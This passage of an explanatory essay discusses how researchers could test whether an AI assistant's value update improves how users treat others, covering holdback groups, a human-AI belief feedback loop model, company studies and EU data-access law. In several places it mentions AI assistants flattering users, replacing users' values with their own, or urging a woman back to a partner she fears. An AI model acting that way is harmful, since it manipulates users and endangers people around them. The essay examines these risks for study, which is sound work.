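If rival companies change their models in the same month, a study of trends before and after can't show whose change mattered. Qiu and colleagues thought rivals' releases were unlikely to explain the changes in trend they found in the WildChat data, because those releases didn't coincide with the dates when the site switched model versions. A randomised trial is safer, since a rival's change reaches both groups.

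Use of rival assistants can shrink the measured difference between the two groups. If people in both groups take 30% of their quarrels to a rival assistant that already asks about the other side, an effect of ten points would appear as seven. Researchers who know the 30% figure can correct for this by dividing seven by 0.7, provided the quarrels people take elsewhere are like the rest. If every company has adopted the behaviour, though, no single company can create a group without it. Volunteers could agree to have the old behaviour in all the assistants they use, but rival companies would have to cooperate to provide it.

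Other effects appear only when nearly everyone has the update. In a small pilot, a user's sister may take an apology as a sign that the user has thought hard about their own behavior. Once people know that assistants encourage apologies, the same words may mean less to her. The pilot can't show this, because nearly all apologies made during it still come from people without the update.

The two-stage design described earlier, which updates a different share of users in each town, can reveal such effects. If recipients accept 60% of apologies where a quarter of users have the update, 56% where half do and 48% where everyone does (invented figures), apologies are losing their value as the update spreads. But some changes would happen to a whole society at once, and researchers would have almost nothing to compare it with. For example, scriptwriters may start to portray quarrels differently,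 or courts may give less weight to a defendant's remorse.

### Whose criterion

An assistant used worldwide also serves people who disagree about what they owe one another. In some families, a younger sister is expected to apologise to an older one, whoever was at fault. If an update made the assistant encourage a fair hearing for both sisters, these families might think it was teaching disrespect.

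Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews with Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. It found that hope and alarm about AI tended to coexist within each person rather than divide people into camps. This is mildly encouraging, but the interviews covered what people want from AI, not how siblings should settle a quarrel, and they excluded people who don't use Claude.

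Because people disagree about what counts as a moral improvement, the evidence can't support a single worldwide verdict, but the effects of the change can still be measured. The developer can register several criteria, written with people from different societies, and publish the same results judged by each. These criteria may partly overlap, since families that disagree about who should apologise may still agree that nobody should be afraid to go home.

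Sharma and colleagues come close to a criterion that leaves values to each person. They count people as empowered in a situation when their beliefs about it are accurate, their value judgements are authentically their own, and their actions fit their values. On this view, an AI that replaces a user's values with its own risks disempowering her, even if the change is meant to help her. People in very different societies could accept much of this, but it doesn't protect those affected by the user's actions. A man who sincerely believes that his wife should obey him, and acts on that belief, could meet all three conditions. To judge how he treats her, researchers need a moral premise that he would reject.

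### When the assistant shapes the people who judge it

The last objection is the most fundamental. If people and an assistant learn their views from each other, people's approval may only reflect what the assistant told them. Qiu and colleagues' model shows when such a feedback loop gets out of control.

The model has *N* agents, one AI and *N* − 1 people, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. For example, it might be how often someone who shouts in a quarrel was also in the wrong about what started it. At every step:

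1. Each person makes a new observation, which contains some random error.
2. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs. Its trust in each person is λ₁.
3. Each person combines their own observations with the AI's belief. Their trust in the AI is λ₂.

Trust of 0 means ignoring someone's belief, and trust of 1 means taking it to be as reliable as they claim. Trust of 0.2 means giving the belief a fifth of the weight they claim for it.

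The information an AI gives a person already includes what she told it, but she treats all of it as new evidence. She becomes more confident, the AI learns from her increased confidence, and it passes that confidence on to everyone else. If people used only their own observations, their errors would average out and they would all approach the truth.

Suppose each person starts with one unit of evidence. The AI collects (*N* − 1)λ₁ units, and each person takes λ₂ of that back. One round trip therefore turns each unit into (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. With *N* = 101, there are 100 people:

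| Trust in each direction | Echo after one round trip | Echo after five round trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 | 1,024 |

With trust of 0.05, the echoes die away and new observations keep moving people towards the truth. With trust of 0.2, the echoes of the first observations quadruple on every trip, and new observations, which arrive at a steady rate, never outweigh them. Qiu and colleagues prove that people have zero probability of converging on the truth when (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ exceeds 1, which for 100 people with equal trust in both directions means trust above about 0.1. In their simulations just above that threshold, the group settled on a false value every time and grew ever more confident in it.

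A false value may still be close to the truth. If the 100 people's first errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the group's final error will typically be less than a tenth of one person's usual error. The loop is more dangerous if people start with the same prejudice, because it preserves a shared error that later evidence would have corrected.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small language model played 100 people and an authority they consulted, though the authority got its views from them. On each of four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. This shows that the loop doesn't depend on numerical estimates, but simulated people may be much easier to sway than real ones.

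Several of the model's assumptions are unrealistic:

- **People never talk to one another.** In reality, a friend may have evidence that the AI lacks. But friends who repeat what the AI told them would strengthen the echo.
- **Nobody allows for the echo.** Developers know that their models influence users and could correct for it. People can also check some claims for themselves.
- **The AI learns from people at every step.** Developers release new versions at intervals, and some of what a model learns doesn't come from human opinion.
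- **Trust doesn't depend on the size of the group.** With a billion users, trust of only 0.00004 in each direction would pass the threshold. Qiu and colleagues accept that people tend to trust each member of a group less as it grows. If the AI simply averages its users' beliefs, λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1), and the threshold is passed only if λ₂ exceeds 1, which means that people trust the AI more than themselves.
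- **The question has a correct answer.** Some moral questions may not have one. People's views could still become more alike, but nobody could call the result false in the model's sense.

The model therefore shows that a loop of this kind is possible, but not that one exists. That possibility still affects how researchers should interpret surveys taken after deployment. Suppose that two years after the quarrel update, 90% of a million respondents say it was an improvement, and most are very sure. If the loop is weak, those are a million partly independent judgements, but if it is strong, many of them repeat the same early judgement. In that case, interviewing another million people wouldn't help, and people's growing certainty wouldn't be evidence that they were right.

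Developers can strengthen the loop by training the next model on users' approval. Sharma and colleagues found that a preference model, which scores answers during training, sometimes scored the more disempowering answers higher even though it was built to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

Researchers can collect some evidence that the system's influence on people's opinions doesn't affect. They can record people's standards before the release and apply those standards later. They can also measure outcomes other than opinions, such as whether someone repaid a loan or needed treatment for an injury. A holdback group, which doesn't receive the new behaviour, helps too, although its members will still pick up some of the system's influence from friends. The developer can weaken the feedback between users' opinions and the system's training by leaving out ratings from people who have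 used the new behaviour.

### What companies publish

Developers now publish a lot about their users, but little of it shows how a change in a model affected those users' lives. In *Societal Impacts*, Anthropic says it measures Claude's effect on how people think, work and relate to one another. Its most relevant study so far, *Wellbeing and AI use* (2 December 2026), found that people's wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, reports that Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users in March and followed up with 624 of them in September. Users rated their life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships, and Anthropic matched their answers to records of what they had done with Claude.

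Six months is longer than any of the randomised trials of AI advice described earlier, and having survey answers and usage records for the same people is useful. But causation could run in either direction, since people whose lives are going well may find it easier to use AI deliberately. The follow-up also covers only 28% of the original group. A link between wellbeing and use can't show how a new version of Claude affected anyone, and users' ratings of their relationships leave out the views of the other people in them.

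OpenAI has published a very large study of ordinary use and a randomised trial, but both are about other questions. *How people are using ChatGPT* describes who uses the product and for what. *Better answers, broader thinking* reports the trial, run with researchers at Bocconi University, in which more than 1,000 students did a real university assignment. Access to ChatGPT and training in critical thinking each improved their work in different ways. The trial shows that OpenAI can support and publish a randomised study of people, but it measured the quality of an assignment, not how anyone treated others.

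As of early December 2026, no developer seems to have published a trial that randomly assigned users to two versions of a model, followed them for months and asked the people around them how they had behaved. Some may have such results internally.

Privacy explains part of the gap. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so they couldn't follow a user from a quarrel to an apology a week later. A panel study could follow users over time with their consent.

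### What outside researchers can obtain

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that data on real use is concentrated in a handful of labs. It describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude conversations. Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the totals independently. This lets outsiders choose the questions, but they still depend on the company's tools and its willingness to continue. Totals from conversations also can't show what happened to people afterwards.

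Companies can withdraw voluntary access to their data. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter ended free access for academic researchers in 2023 and that Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle a year later. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check independently whether new protections for teenagers on social media work, and much the same question applies to an AI value change.

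The EU has begun to give researchers a legal right to data. Its Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks they create for society. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which cover risks to users' mental well-being.

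Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request data from these companies to study such risks or check whether a company's remedies work. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of the data they may request, including records of what individual users saw, logs of changes to moderation systems, and the results of A/B tests. A company can't refuse automatically on commercial grounds, though these may justify stricter conditions for access.

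That is close to what a researcher would need for the quarrel update, but there are several obstacles. One is that the right may not cover conversations about quarrels. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and that it is unclear whether ordinary chat will count. They think there is a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Researchers without vetted status can request only publicly accessible data from ChatGPT's interface, and they would learn little about private conversations from it.

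The process is also new. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) says that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May and were still assessing them. Most were for data from social media platforms. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that by September the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

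More fundamentally, a right to data doesn't help researchers if nobody collected the data. The regulation allows for cases where a company can't provide something because it doesn't exist. If OpenAI gives an update to everyone and keeps no holdback group, researchers can't request a comparison afterwards. OpenAI also can't hand over the sister's account if nobody asked her for it.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives outside researchers no comparable right. Its scientific panel of independent experts advises regulators and warns them about risks from general-purpose models, but doesn't survey users. The Act does raise the question of comparison, because it prohibits AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to make people take a decision they "would not have otherwise taken", if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Tappin notes that neither the Act nor its guidelines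 define "otherwise". It could mean a decision made without AI or one made with a different version. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, so a company might one day benefit from having kept a holdback group for comparison.

The nearest thing to a proposal for independent access in Britain also concerns social media. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) describes a year-long inquiry by an expert taskforce, which concluded that researchers still face significant barriers and set out steps towards a more secure system of access. No independent body seems to run a long-term panel that follows both AI users and the people close to them.

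Such a panel would need several organisations. The developer can assign versions of the assistant but has an interest in the result. A university or national statistics office can interview both sisters over several years but can't change the assistant. A regulator could hold the registered criterion and the list of who got which version, and ensure that the results are published whether or not the developer likes them. Without a developer's help, outside researchers can still run trials with a browser extension, as Qiu and colleagues suggest, but these would be smaller.

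### Three positions

A developer can still gather evidence on whether the quarrel update was a moral improvement once the system is used worldwide, because it can give one behaviour to some people and not to others. It is nearly impossible to show whether AI assistants as a whole have made humanity morally better. People adopted them for their own reasons while much else was changing, and there is no second world without them for comparison.

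The existing evidence fits a more moderate position, that researchers can establish only local and specific effects, such as how two weeks without AI affects loneliness. This limit may not be permanent. The evidence is short-term partly because trials ended after a few weeks and developers gave new versions to everyone. A specific effect can also matter a great deal if it recurs in millions of families.

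The third position is that researchers can learn much more if developers keep comparison groups by design. This is the most convincing of the three for a single value change. If randomly chosen pairs and towns keep the old behaviour for years while getting every other improvement, researchers can estimate lasting effects on users, on the people they quarrel with and on local norms. They still won't learn how the change affects a whole civilisation, and if the update is good, the comparison groups will go without it for years.

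The developer has to decide this before the release. If it waits until everyone has had the new behaviour for two years, it can still move some people back to the old one, but those people will keep the habits they formed under the new one.

### Whether harm is easier to show

Even with comparison groups, a developer may find it easier to show that an update did harm than that it did good. People who disagree about what a good family looks like mostly agree that injuries are bad. A single serious harm can also count against an update, while a claim of improvement has to pass every check. The criterion registered for the quarrel update requires a rise in fair hearings and lists five conditions, any of which would spoil the result. Suppose the update really is good, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and each of the five checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If these chances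 are independent, the update has a 0.8 × 0.95⁵, or about 62%, chance of passing.

Harm isn't always easier to show, though. Averages can hide effects on a small group, as OpenAI warned about emotional use of ChatGPT, and a rare harm is especially hard to detect if it also happens without AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 in every million users would return to a violent partner during a trial without the update, and that the update raises this to 101. To detect the difference reliably, a trial would need about 1.6 billion people per group, which is more people than use ChatGPT each week. If the update doubled the number to 200, about 235,000 per group would be enough.

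For the rarest harms, researchers have to investigate individual cases. A transcript in which the assistant urges a woman to return to a partner she fears, followed by her account of why she went, can be good evidence of harm even if no statistic changes. Individual cases can't show a general improvement in how people treat each other, because one happy reconciliation is little evidence about the average.

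So harm is easier to show when it is severe and traceable or fairly common, and harder when it is rare and resembles what happens anyway. The difference justifies acting on a suspicion of serious harm before there is proof. If withdrawing the update would forgo a benefit *B* when it is safe and prevent a harm *H* when it isn't, withdrawing it is better on average once the probability of harm exceeds:

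*B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

If the harm from an update would be nine times as large as the benefit, a probability of harm above 10% is enough to justify pausing the update and investigating, though it is far too low to justify announcing that the update was harmful. A developer should need much stronger evidence to announce an improvement, because waiting to make that claim puts nobody in danger.

The difference doesn't justify always preferring the old version. Flattery can also send people back to violent partners or keep sisters apart, and those harms may get less attention because they began before anyone started measuring. A developer that checks only the new version for harm will tend to keep the old one, so it should apply the same checks to both.

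A failure to show improvement is not evidence of harm, because the trial may have been too small or the societies involved may disagree about the criterion. In that case, the developer can still keep the new version for ordinary reasons, such as fewer factual errors, without claiming that it made people treat each other better.
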